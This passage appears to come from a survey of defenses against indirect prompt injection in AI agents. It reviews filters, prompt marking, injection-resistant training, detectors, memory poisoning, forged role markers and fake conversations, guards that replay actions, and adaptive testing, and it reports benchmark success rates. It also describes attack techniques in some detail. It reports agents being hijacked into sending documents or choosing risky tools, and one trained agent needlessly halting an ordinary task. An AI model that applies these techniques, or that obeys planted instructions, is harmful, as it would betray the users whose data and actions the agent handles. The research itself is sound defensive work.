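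Once GPT-4o could choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defense fell from about 70% to 9%. With Llama 3.3 70B it fell only from 63% to 53%, possibly because that model tended to call every available tool. Calling every tool also gave it a perfect utility score, since the benchmark checked only whether the agent had called the expected tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent for security evaluations.

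They then built a stronger, three-stage attack for AgentDojo's Slack environment. The first stage uses one of AgentDojo's own attacks. If it fails, the second disguises the instruction as trusted metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy for the defense to remove. If that fails too, a language model that is told which defense is in use rewrites the injection for up to ten rounds, based on the defense's responses. The table shows how much each stage added to ASR.

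| Defense | AgentDojo's attack | Disguised as metadata | Adaptive rewriting | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Most of the attacks that got past PromptArmor needed only a better disguise, not adaptive rewriting. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer held up better because it regenerates the whole output, while PromptArmor deletes only the passages its guard has identified. They designed both the Sanitizer and the attacks, so their results may misstate the size of the gap. The Sanitizer also failed in a way that a plain detector could not. When an injection was written in Braille characters, it noted the danger and then decoded the Braille into English for the agent.

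Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in PromptArmor with much simpler attacks. They planted instructions in general question-answering data for Llama 3.1 8B. With PromptArmor, 2% of the attacks worked when the injection included an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions, but 22% worked when it contained only the new task. With DataFilter, about 2% of each type worked. In their guard prompt for PromptArmor, they asked only whether the data contained an injection and didn't mention the user's request, so a version that compares the data with the request might do better.

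Results against adaptive attackers depend heavily on the attacker. Shi, Zhu and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.34% for PromptArmor when an automated search revised its attack templates against the defense. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a stronger attack, in which a reasoning model repeatedly rewrote the injections, and reported ASRs of 93% for PromptArmor and 83% for DataFilter. Some of the injections that got past DataFilter were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task. A filter that can only check whether the text fits the request will find these hard to rule out.

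An attacker may need to plant only a false value, not an instruction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense doesn't stop this kind of attack, which could supply the wrong address for a payment the user requested. The address has the right format and the agent needs it to make the payment, so catching the substitution would require checking the address against a record that the attacker can't edit.

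## Marking untrusted text and training the model to disregard it

Filters are meant to keep the attacker's text away from the agent. Developers can instead let the agent read all twelve emails and try to make the model treat them as information, not as requests to carry out. They can do this through the prompt, which takes a few lines of code, or by training the model, which requires access to its weights.

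### Marks, reminders and warnings

The simplest method is a warning in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed also changing how the untrusted text looks. The three versions of this method, called spotlighting, are delimiters, datamarking and encoding. Sandwiching, a separate method, repeats the user's request.

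| Method | What the software does | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | Tells the model not to obey instructions in emails | Work out which text came from an email |
| Delimiters | Puts a symbol before and after the emails | Keep track of which text lies between the symbols |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space in the emails with a rare character | Read through the marks and obey nothing that carries them |
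| Encoding | Converts the emails to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits | Decode the emails without obeying them |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the request for a summary after each tool output | Give the request more weight than the emails |

Hines and colleagues tested these methods, except sandwiching, on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to reply with only a keyword. Without a defense, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in more than half of its summaries. A warning barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores on four ordinary language tests, but encoding lowered them severely because GPT-3.5 made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

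An inbox agent is a harder case. The models in this test had no tools, and an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned the summary altogether. An agent can write a good summary and still send the documents to an attacker, which would be counted here as a failed attack.

Two later studies tested delimiters and sandwiching on AgentDojo with static attacks. The table shows the attack success rates. The first two rows come from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and the others from *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026).

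| Model | No defense | Delimiters | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 33.3% | 29.1% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% | 43.9% | 34.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 11.7% | 11.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.8% | 0.9% | 3.8% |

Delimiters did little for four of the five models but worked well on Qwen3.8 27B, so developers have to test them on the model they use. Neither team tested datamarking or encoding, which had done much better than delimiters in 2024. Combining methods may also help. Instructional hardening, which uses both brackets and reminders, helped on INFUSE.

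Sandwiching can interfere with ordinary work. With no attacker present, it lowered Gemma's score from 57% to 33% on a test of conversations with several user messages. Dhouib and colleagues repeated the original request after every tool output, so the reminder was probably out of date once the user had asked for something else. Repeating the latest request instead might avoid this.

### Why a mark is not a boundary

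Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as voices. Callers made free calls by imitating the control tones, until phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. A language model has only one channel. Marking text makes the model less likely to obey it, but if the model obeys anyway, the software runs the resulting tool call like any other.

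Attackers can also forge or avoid some marks. Someone who knows the delimiters can write a closing delimiter into an email, which is why Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters. Datamarking that only replaces spaces leaves text without spaces unmarked. If the defense encodes untrusted text with a simple letter-swapping code, an attacker can write text that becomes a readable instruction once encoded, though Base64 prevents this.

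A developer can make forgery much harder by choosing a new random mark for every model call. If the mark has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*^*k*, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. But the attacker doesn't need to forge the mark if the model follows instructions in marked text.

### StruQ and reserved markers

Training can teach a model what a mark means, so the prompt doesn't have to explain it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reserves special tokens to separate the instruction from the data. Before the model reads an email, the software deletes any copies of those tokens from it, so an attacker can't forge them. This way the software enforces where the data begins, but only the training makes the model ignore instructions in the data.

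The training examples each have an instruction and a correct answer, and many include some data. Chen, Piet and colleagues left half of the examples alone. In the other half, wherever there was data, they added an instruction from another example to it. Half of these additions began with a fake answer, to make the original task look finished. The correct answer stayed the same, so the model learned by minimizing

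−log *p*(answer to the real instruction | real instruction, data with a planted instruction)

With this defense, every hand-written attack tested on two 7-billion-parameter models succeeded at most 2% of the time, including one that had succeeded 96% of the time without it. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Attacks whose wording was improved by automated search still succeeded much more often. All the tests used single text tasks without tools.

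### SecAlign and the order of instructions

StruQ shows the model only the right answer. *SecAlign* (2024) also shows it the wrong one. Each training example pairs an input *x*, which contains an injection, with a preferred answer *y*₊ to the user's instruction and a rejected answer *y*₋ to the injected one. The model minimizes a standard preference-training loss,

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

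where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model comes to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%.

SecAlign had a serious flaw that appeared only when researchers applied it to a larger model and tested that model as an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecAlign cut Llama 3.3 70B's benign utility on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training injections always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the instructions in the system prompt, so the trained model ignored the request and often returned nothing.

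Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the injections to the beginning of the data and replaces training answers written by an old model with answers from the model about to be trained. Either change alone left the agent nearly useless, but the two together worked.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Varied positions, old model's answers | 15.5% | 0.0% |
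| End position only, own answers | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign (both changes) | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Utility probably won't rise the same way on other models, because the original Llama model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls, and the training happened to fix these faults. On Qwen3.6 27B, Meta-SecAlign cut ASR from 26.7% to 2.2% and lowered utility slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

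Other teams found larger drops in utility. The released 8-billion-parameter version had a benign utility of 29.9% in tests by He and colleagues, compared with 40.2% for the original model. When Dhouib and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma, utility fell by seven points on AgentDojo and sixteen on AgentDyn, where tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in tool outputs.

The training seems to help an agent that only summarizes handle such instructions. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the 70-billion-parameter model did so correctly 79% of the time, up from 20%. It should therefore be better at reporting a manager's request without acting on it. But training a model to distrust instructions in data doesn't teach it the limits of the user's own request. The SecAlign model that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested overstepped restrictive requests more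 often than the original model.

### RAISED and unfinished tasks

Dhouib and colleagues investigated why trained agents lose utility. In one example, a user asks the agent to change a password, and the service emails a verification code. The original Gemma model reads the code and finishes the job. A model trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe stops and asks the user for the code, even though it can read the inbox and was told to finish the task alone.

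The likely cause is that the training repeatedly penalizes the model for acting on instructions in tool outputs and rarely rewards it for following useful ones. Of seven harmless tasks that the original Gemma model completed, the model failed to finish four after training with the Meta-SecAlign recipe and all seven after ordinary supervised training. The team picked these tasks to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

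RAISED trains the model to behave as if the injection weren't there:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents a small set of tools, a user request and a program that checks success. Many of the requests require following guidance that a tool returns.
2. The frozen copy solves the task, and the software records its next-token probabilities at every step.
3. The frozen copy writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request.
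4. A second copy reads the same trajectory, sometimes with the injections and sometimes without, and learns to reproduce the recorded probabilities.

The loss is the sum over all steps *i* of

KL( *q*ᵢ ‖ *p*( · | *h*ᵢ) )

where *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's recorded probabilities, *p* is the probabilities from the copy in training, and *h*ᵢ is the text so far, with or without injections. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. In the inbox example, the training pushes the model toward the summary it would have written without the attacker's instruction, while the rest of the email can still affect what it does.

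On Gemma, RAISED cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 53.4% to 1.6% on AgentDyn, and lowered benign utility by less than two points on each. To separate the effect of the loss function from that of the training data, Dhouib and colleagues also trained Gemma on an existing set of tool-use conversations. With this data, training the model to match probabilities gave 55.5% utility on AgentDyn, compared with 48.6% for preference training, at a similar attack success rate. Training on tasks the model had invented itself instead raised utility to 60.0%, mostly because those tasks included a lot of legitimate guidance.

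These results cover only static attacks. The team also tried an automated attacker, but against most of the models it never found a first successful attack to refine, and the team sensibly doesn't count this as evidence of security. RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes, so an agent that sends unauthorized emails with no attacker involved would probably keep doing so.

### More injections, weaker training

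StruQ and SecAlign train on simple, ready-made injections. Stronger attacks might make better training material, so He and colleagues compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains an attacking model by rewarding it whenever an agent obeys its injection. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

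He and colleagues then trained the agent on each collection, using both supervised training and reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested it on 40 AgentDojo tasks against three attacks not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. Its last column uses injections from PIPETTE, the team's own system.

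| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons, but only the first gap is large, and the others are one or two tasks each. This is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but only weak evidence that it usually makes an agent less safe.

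He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once an attacking model finds a technique that works, such as pretending that the user's task is finished, it can earn more rewards by rewording the same technique. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording rather than technique. PIPETTE collected even more injections from Qwen3 4B (8,299) and produced the strongest agents, so the number of injections isn't itself the problem.

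### How PIPETTE works

PIPETTE's attacking half rewards new techniques directly. One language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The software condenses these descriptions into a list of up to 32 techniques. Another model then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully the known techniques explain a new injection. The extra reward is

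success × (1 − explained share)

where success is 1 if the agent obeyed and 0 otherwise. The software rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so a technique soon stops earning the extra reward. The same rating showed that PIPETTE's list explained an unseen family of attacks much better than RL-Hammer's did, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.20 on Qwen3 4B. But the team hasn't compared these ratings with human judgments, and it doesn't claim that repetition is the only cause of the gap.

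The defending half trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The agent earns rewards for making these checks and for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

A reward for the whole run can't show which step went wrong, so PIPETTE also scores each token the agent writes:

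log [ *p*(token | told to ignore the injection) / *p*(token | told to follow it) ]

Tokens that continue the summary should get positive scores, and tokens that start sending the documents should get negative ones. The software can calculate these scores only in training, when the injection's location is known. Adding the token score to the other rewards raised Qwen3 4B's benign utility from 60.8% to 64.9%, compared with 61.9% for the original model.

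With PIPETTE, five static attacks on AgentDojo had an average success rate of 0.48% on Qwen3 4B and 0.43% on Llama 3.1 8B. He et al. also ran two persistent attacks, TAP and a genetic search that builds new injections from earlier ones, with about 250 attempts per task. These hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.6 27B and gpt-oss-20b. The largest improvement was on gpt-oss-20b, where the genetic search's success rate fell from 92.5% of tasks before training to 10% afterward.

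Even if the 40 tasks had been chosen at random, four hijackings would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. He and colleagues chose tasks on which static attacks had already worked against an undefended Qwen3 4B, so the rates describe tasks already known to be vulnerable. However, the attacker was a small model with no instructions about PIPETTE, and a stronger one might do better.

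It is also unclear whether PIPETTE avoids leaving tasks unfinished. The team used AgentDyn for training, so it couldn't serve as an unseen test. They measured benign utility on AgentDojo, which contains few legitimate instructions in tool outputs.

### Does refusal training carry over?

Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests does little against most injections because, as Chen, Piet and colleagues also note, the injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Refusing the whole task would also be the wrong response, because the user still wants it done.

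He and colleagues had to generate their attacks using models with the refusal behavior removed, because safety-trained models often declined to write injections. A request to write an injection looks harmful, but the finished injection may look like a routine request to forward a file. Refusal training should help more when an injection asks for something the model would also refuse from its user, such as a threatening message.

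BrowserART and AgentHarm, two benchmarks from 2024, tested agents on harmful requests from their own users. BrowserART found that models that refused such requests in chat often carried them out when controlling a browser. Refusal training can therefore be less effective in agents, even against the kind of attack it was designed for. A good score on either benchmark would be weak evidence that an agent can resist a malicious email in an innocent user's inbox.

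Training a model to rank instructions by their source is closer to what an agent needs, but its results vary widely. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way, yet AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 47% of the time in He and colleagues' tests. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues measured much lower AgentDojo rates for two commercial models, 0.2% for GPT-5 and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose providers may also use other safeguards. But a model that rarely follows injected instructions to take actions, such as sending documents to a stranger, may still follow instructions to change its text, such as a summary. On SEP, a benchmark of text tasks, GPT-5 followed 53% of injections and Gemini 3 Pro 75%, compared with 4% for Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model.

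## Checking how errors build up over a long run

An agent may read dozens of tool outputs in one task, and a defense has to judge every one of them. An error rate that looks small for a single email can therefore be large for the whole task. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *n* harmless outputs is

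1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a 1% false-positive rate per tool output, a task with 20 outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with 100 outputs has a 63% chance. If the software stops the task at every alarm, it will stop almost one in five 20-output tasks even when there is no attacker.

### Predicted and measured false alarms

Liu's replay of AgentDojo can test this formula because it measured false alarms per output and per task. The 97 tasks produced 339 outputs, about 3.5 per task.

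| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks with a false alarm, predicted | Tasks with a false alarm, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestSavant | 3% | 11% | 10% |
| Sheltron | 11% | 32% | 29% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 60% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 71% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 32% | 74% | 54% |

The formula is accurate for detectors that raise few false alarms, but it overestimates false alarms for some of the others. Using the average task length could cause part of this overestimate. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but the formula would predict false alarms in only 59% of PIGuard's tasks.

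But the detectors all ran on the same tasks, so task length can't explain the differences between them. Based on the percentages, PIGuard flagged 100 outputs across 58 tasks, ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 across 67, and Prompt Guard 1 flagged 108 across 52. False alarms therefore cluster in the same tasks more for some detectors than for others.

The likely cause is that detectors react to the format of an output, and a tool returns the same format every time. A task that calls one tool three times will then tend to get three false alarms or none. Format clearly affects PIGuard's results. The README files it wrongly flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and when Liu removed the markup, PIGuard's false-positive rate on READMEs fell from 24.6% to 5.6%.

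When a detector's errors cluster on one tool, tasks that use that tool fail more often, while other tasks are spared. An agent that calls the tool in every task could fail nearly all of them, even if the detector's average error rate across all tools looks acceptable.

Results from live agents suggest that a replay is a reasonable guide. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 with three models on AgentDojo. The defense interrupted 61% to 65% of harmless tasks, close to the replay's 69%, and cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 78% to 41%. PIGuard did less damage than its replay suggested. In *ROPE* (2026), a GPT-4o mini agent completed 38 of 57 harmless tasks without a defense and 25 with PIGuard. That test covered only three of AgentDojo's four environments, and an agent can sometimes finish a task without the output it lost.

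### Dropping an output or stopping the task

Misses also add up, but how fast depends on what the software does after an alarm. Suppose an attacker plants *m* injections in the outputs the agent will read. The detector catches each one with probability *d*, and the agent obeys a missed one with probability *a*. If the software drops flagged outputs and carries on, at least one attack succeeds with probability

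1 − [1 − (1 − *d*)*a*]^*m*

If the software stops at the first alarm, the attack has to succeed before the detector catches anything. The probability is then

(1 − *d*)*a* × (1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)

Here *r* is the chance that the detector misses an injection and the agent ignores it, so that the run continues to the next injection. The table uses a detector that catches 70% of injections and an agent that obeys 30% of those it reads. The figures for harmless tasks are based on 20 outputs and a 1% false-positive rate. When the software drops outputs, they are also based on the agent needing half of the 20.

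| Response to an alarm | Harmless tasks lost | Attack success, 1 injection | Attack success, 5 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the output | 10% | 9% | 38% |
| Stop the task | 18% | 9% | 11% |

These figures assume that the detector's misses are independent, which is plausible only if the attacker words the five injections differently. A detector gives identical texts the same score, so either all five copies get through or none do. The attack would then succeed 25% of the time, whether the software drops flagged outputs or stops the task. Varying the wording therefore helps the attacker when the software drops outputs but hurts when it stops the task.

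As the INFUSE results for single models suggested, a longer run isn't necessarily more dangerous, since it may contain no more injections than a short one.

Stopping a run keeps the agent from finishing the user's task, even when every alarm is correct. In one test in *CT0* (2026), a guard blocked 145 of 165 attacks on an agent. This reduced extra tool requests from 11 to 3, but it also reduced completed user tasks from 154 to 17. The agent had been ignoring most of the injections, so the guard mainly interrupted runs that would have ended well.

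### Detectors that read only the beginning

PIGuard, ProtectAI v2 and Prismor read at most 512 tokens of a text, and Liu's tests cut off anything after that point. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender read up to 2,048 tokens, less than a third of a 7,000-token web page. An attacker who can write at the end of a long page can put an injection past the limits of all five detectors. Injections placed at the end were also the most successful in the original AgentDojo tests.

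Prompt Guard's documentation recommends scanning long inputs in 512-token segments, and Liu used the highest segment score. A 7,000-token page has 14 segments. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page has a 13% chance of at least one, and a task that reads 20 such pages has a 94% chance. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using whole outputs of realistic length rather than single segments.

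Splitting can also cut an instruction in two at a segment boundary. Sheltron reduces this risk by using overlapping segments.

### Instructions spread over outputs and tasks

Overlapping segments don't help when the attacker splits the instruction deliberately. *Divide and Inject* (2026) describes an attack that places two incomplete fragments far apart in outside content, with a cue for the agent to combine them. A detector might still flag the cue because it addresses the agent. But the cue doesn't name the attacker's action or target, so a judge has little to compare with the user's request.

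Other attacks depend on timing, and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes two benchmarks for them. In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads a chain of plausible reasons over several records, and the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate lookups. AgentDojo-MQ keeps an agent running across several user requests and includes delayed attacks.

Text that affects an agent only later is a particular problem for filters that compare a tool output with the user's current request. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their email on Monday and to pay some invoices on Tuesday. If text from the email stays in the context, it could influence the payments. The filter checked that text on Monday, before the user had asked for any payments, and won't check it again unless the software rescans old text at each new request.

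### Text that returns from memory

Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of notes they search during later tasks. A language model often decides what to save and rewrites it before saving it. A claim from an untrusted source can therefore reappear as one of the agent's own notes, with no sign of who made it.

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added three false records to a memory containing 300 genuine ones: a technical fact, a report of a past incident and a recommended policy. None explicitly told the agent which tool to use, but together they made a risky tool, such as one that shuts down a server, look preferable to a safe one that inspects its logs. Across ten models and three benchmarks, agents chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks. When the researchers delivered the records through ordinary conversation, so that the memory system rewrote them, the attack's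 success rate fell by only 9.9 percentage points on average.

The three records were more convincing together because they seemed to be independent evidence. In one comparison, using three records of the same kind lowered the attack's success rate from 78.6% to 59.4%. A filter that checks records one at a time can't detect this agreement. The attack still succeeded 65.8% of the time with a perplexity filter, 69.8% with a trained classifier and 54.9% with a language model auditing the memory. The attack weakened as the agent added genuine records to its memory, but it still succeeded 43.1% of the time once there were 2,000 of them.

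In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed only one stored entry, which linked a false statement to a trigger phrase. When a later query contains this short phrase, the memory system retrieves the entry. The researchers optimized the trigger to resemble a name, because language models tend to keep names intact when they rewrite text. Up to 95% of queries containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer. The rewriting did stop cruder attacks such as AgentPoison, an earlier method that succeeded at most 2% of the time on two of the three memory systems tested.

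The MemPoison entry also lasted, and the attack still worked 90% to 95% of the time after 40 further rounds of harmless dialogue. Paraphrasing both the new memories and the queries left the attack's success rate at 77% to 89%. The strictest perplexity filter cut it to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% under the loosest filter.

An attack's success may depend more on which model chooses the text to save than on which model answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which one model both saves and answers. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attack succeeded 12% of the time. When a separate memory system saved the text and the same Claude model only wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The two tests used different software and different false statements, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a good reason to check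 text before saving it. A capable model isn't always enough, since GPT-5.4 in Hermes Agent still gave the attacker's answer 71% of the time.

In these experiments, both teams wrote to memory directly or through conversation. An attacker who has only the user's email address would also need the assistant to save something from an email. A developer can prevent this by never saving text from untrusted tool outputs, but then the assistant can't remember useful facts from the inbox. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues suggest tracking where each record came from, which would let the software treat a stranger's claim as untrusted when the assistant retrieves it later.

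### Fake conversations inside one output

In jailbreaks, users often persuade a model gradually over several messages. An attacker who writes an email can't respond to the agent, but can put an entire fake conversation in the email. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn conversations in which a supposed user explains why an extra action is necessary and a supposed assistant agrees to take it. They also forged role markers, the special strings that mark a passage as written by the developer, the user or the model.

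The table shows average attack success for six open models on AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking tasks.

| Content of the injection | Plain text | Forged role markers |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | 5% | 32% |
| Fake conversation | 20% | 39% |

On InjecAgent, the plain fake conversation succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 15% for the plain command. With forged markers, the fake conversation succeeded 52% of the time. Persuasion alone is therefore less reliable than the markers, which make the text look as if it came from someone with authority.

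Software can delete role markers from tool outputs, as StruQ does with its reserved tokens, but it has to recognize altered copies as well as exact ones. When Chang, Jun and Lee changed 10% of the characters in the markers, the attacks still worked better than the plain-text versions on all three models tested.

ProtectAI's detector and the commercial detector Lakera Guard lowered the success of all these attacks on Qwen3 and Grok-3. They were less effective against the plain fake conversation than against the same conversation with forged markers, which suggests that they respond mainly to the markers. They also greatly reduced utility, because a single alarm removed the whole tool output and left the agent with nothing to work on.

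### Guards that watch the run

A guard that sees the whole trajectory can compare the user's request with what the agent does. Reusing a content-safety model for this works badly. *ASEval* (2026) had two chat guards check each turn of an agent's run. Qwen3Guard detected 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful runs, and Llama Guard 3 detected 2.7% to 5.6%. Even when a guard correctly flags a run, it may do so too late to stop the harmful action.

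If one flagged turn marks the whole run as unsafe, checking every turn also lets false alarms accumulate again. *AgentDoG* (2026) instead judges the complete trajectory once, and counts a run as safe if the agent saw an injection but ignored it. This suits an audit, but the agent has already sent the documents by the time the run is judged. The judgment is also difficult. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even frontier models reached an F1 score of only 76.7%, where F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real.

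Other guards check each action before the software executes it. According to *AgentDrift* (2026), MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden. If the agent still proposes the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool output. Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's goal. AgentArmor applies program analysis to the record of the run, and TraceAegis looks for departures from normal behavior.

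Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared these guards with their own, AgentSentry, on AgentDojo. The results below are for GPT-4o, and the attacked columns are averages over three types of attack.

| Defense | Benign utility | Harmless tasks interrupted | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 26.2% |
| MELON | 56.7% | 23.7% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| Task Shield | 71.1% | 22.7% | 53.1% | 4.9% |
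| TraceAegis | 60.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% | 1.9% |
| AgentArmor | 73.2% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentSentry | 76.3% | 2.1% | 74.1% | 0.0% |

All five guards stopped most attacks, but only AgentSentry greatly improved the agent's work under attack. Teams usually tune their own system more carefully than the competing ones, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

Checking actions alone can stop most attacks. TrajGuard, the defense in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), cut attack success on AgentDojo from 41.8% to 1.4% with a check on actions. Adding a check on content reduced attack success to zero, with a benign utility of 52.7%.

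### How AgentSentry tests a planned action

AgentSentry tests whether the agent's next action depends on instructions in a tool output. After each output, it saves the state of the run and has the model propose an action under up to four conditions. It doesn't execute any of these proposals.

1. The model gets the user's request and the original tool output.
2. The model gets the original output with a test question in place of the user's request. The question asks whether the output tries to control the agent, which passages do so and what action they call for.
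3. The software deletes those passages, and the model gets the test question again with the cleaned output.
4. The model gets the user's request and the cleaned output.

The main score compares the first and last conditions:

*p*(planned action | user's request, original output) − *p*(planned action | user's request, cleaned output)

Each *p* is the share of replays that propose the same tool calls with the same arguments. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used one replay per condition, so the score is 1 if the planned action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it survives. AgentSentry intervenes if both the planned action and the action found by the test question disappear. In the inbox example, the plan to send private documents should disappear along with the attacker's text, while a plan to write the summary should survive.

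To catch slower attacks, AgentSentry also tracks the scores across three successive tool outputs. It stores the actions that recent injections tried to trigger, in case the agent proposes one of them later.

In one AgentDojo run, a calendar entry contained an injection aimed at the user's email. The agent's next two actions were looking up a contact and creating an event. AgentSentry allowed them because the agent still planned them after the injection was removed. The agent then planned to read the unread email, but no longer did so once the injection was removed. AgentSentry blocked that action, and the agent finished scheduling the user's lunch.

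Letting the agent continue from the cleaned output accounts for most of AgentSentry's advantage in utility. On 560 attacked workspace cases with Qwen3-Max, the full system had a utility of 92.3%, while a version that detected attacks the same way but stopped the task had 55.4%. No attacks succeeded against either version.

AgentSentry did worse on longer runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built 96 attacked workflows with delayed, distributed and memory-based injections, and 11 of the attacks succeeded (11.5%), compared with none of 949 on AgentDojo. AgentSentry also interfered with 9 of 96 harmless workflows (9%), compared with 2% to 5% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Tracking the scores over time helped most when the agent sent an authorized message to the right person but included data it shouldn't have collected. Without this tracking, successful attacks of this type rose from 7 to 43 out of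 48.

AgentSentry's replays raised the average running time on harmless AgentDojo tasks from 17 to 38 seconds and increased the number of tokens 2.5-fold. AgentSentry also can't detect a false but plausible recipient or account number, since there is no instruction to remove.

Tool outputs can also contain legitimate instructions. Li, Cao and Xiao warn that AttriGuard, a related guard that also replays actions, may misjudge legitimate actions in long workflows or when the user delegates a lot to outside text. If a user tells the agent to do whatever a manager's email asks, the right action disappears when the guard removes the email's instructions, just as an injected one would.

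## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defense

Most of the attack success rates so far come from static attacks. A real attacker whose first email fails can write a different one. If *S* is the set of texts in a test and *X* is the set of all texts an attacker could write, then

max ASR(*x*) over all *x* in *X* ≥ max ASR(*x*) over all *x* in *S*

because *X* includes everything in *S*. A static test therefore gives only an upper bound on protection. *AutoPI* (2026) describes such tests as measuring robustness to a frozen distribution, and notes that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned their results.

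An adaptive test searches more of *X*, so it gives a tighter bound, but not an exact value. If the search finds no successful attack, the defense may be strong, or the attacker may have been too weak to find one.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

The result of an adaptive test depends on what the tester lets the attacker know beforehand and see after each attempt. The attacker may know nothing about the defense, know its published design, or have the weights of every model involved. After each attempt, the attacker may see only whether the attack worked, or may also see the agent's replies or the detector's score.

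Testers must also fix the number of attempts, though it is a rough measure of effort. *Divide and Inject* points out that two attacks with the same number of attempts can differ in time, tokens and money. Testers also have to decide whether the attacker may write a new text for each task or must find one text that works on all of them. Suppose one email works only on the first of two inboxes and another works only on the second. An attacker who can choose an email for each inbox has a 100% success rate, while one who must send the same email to both has a 50% success rate.

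Finally, evaluators must choose what counts as a successful attack, and this choice can change the measured success rate. On the same INFUSE runs, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 19.6% with a language model as judge and 15.4% with automatic checks.

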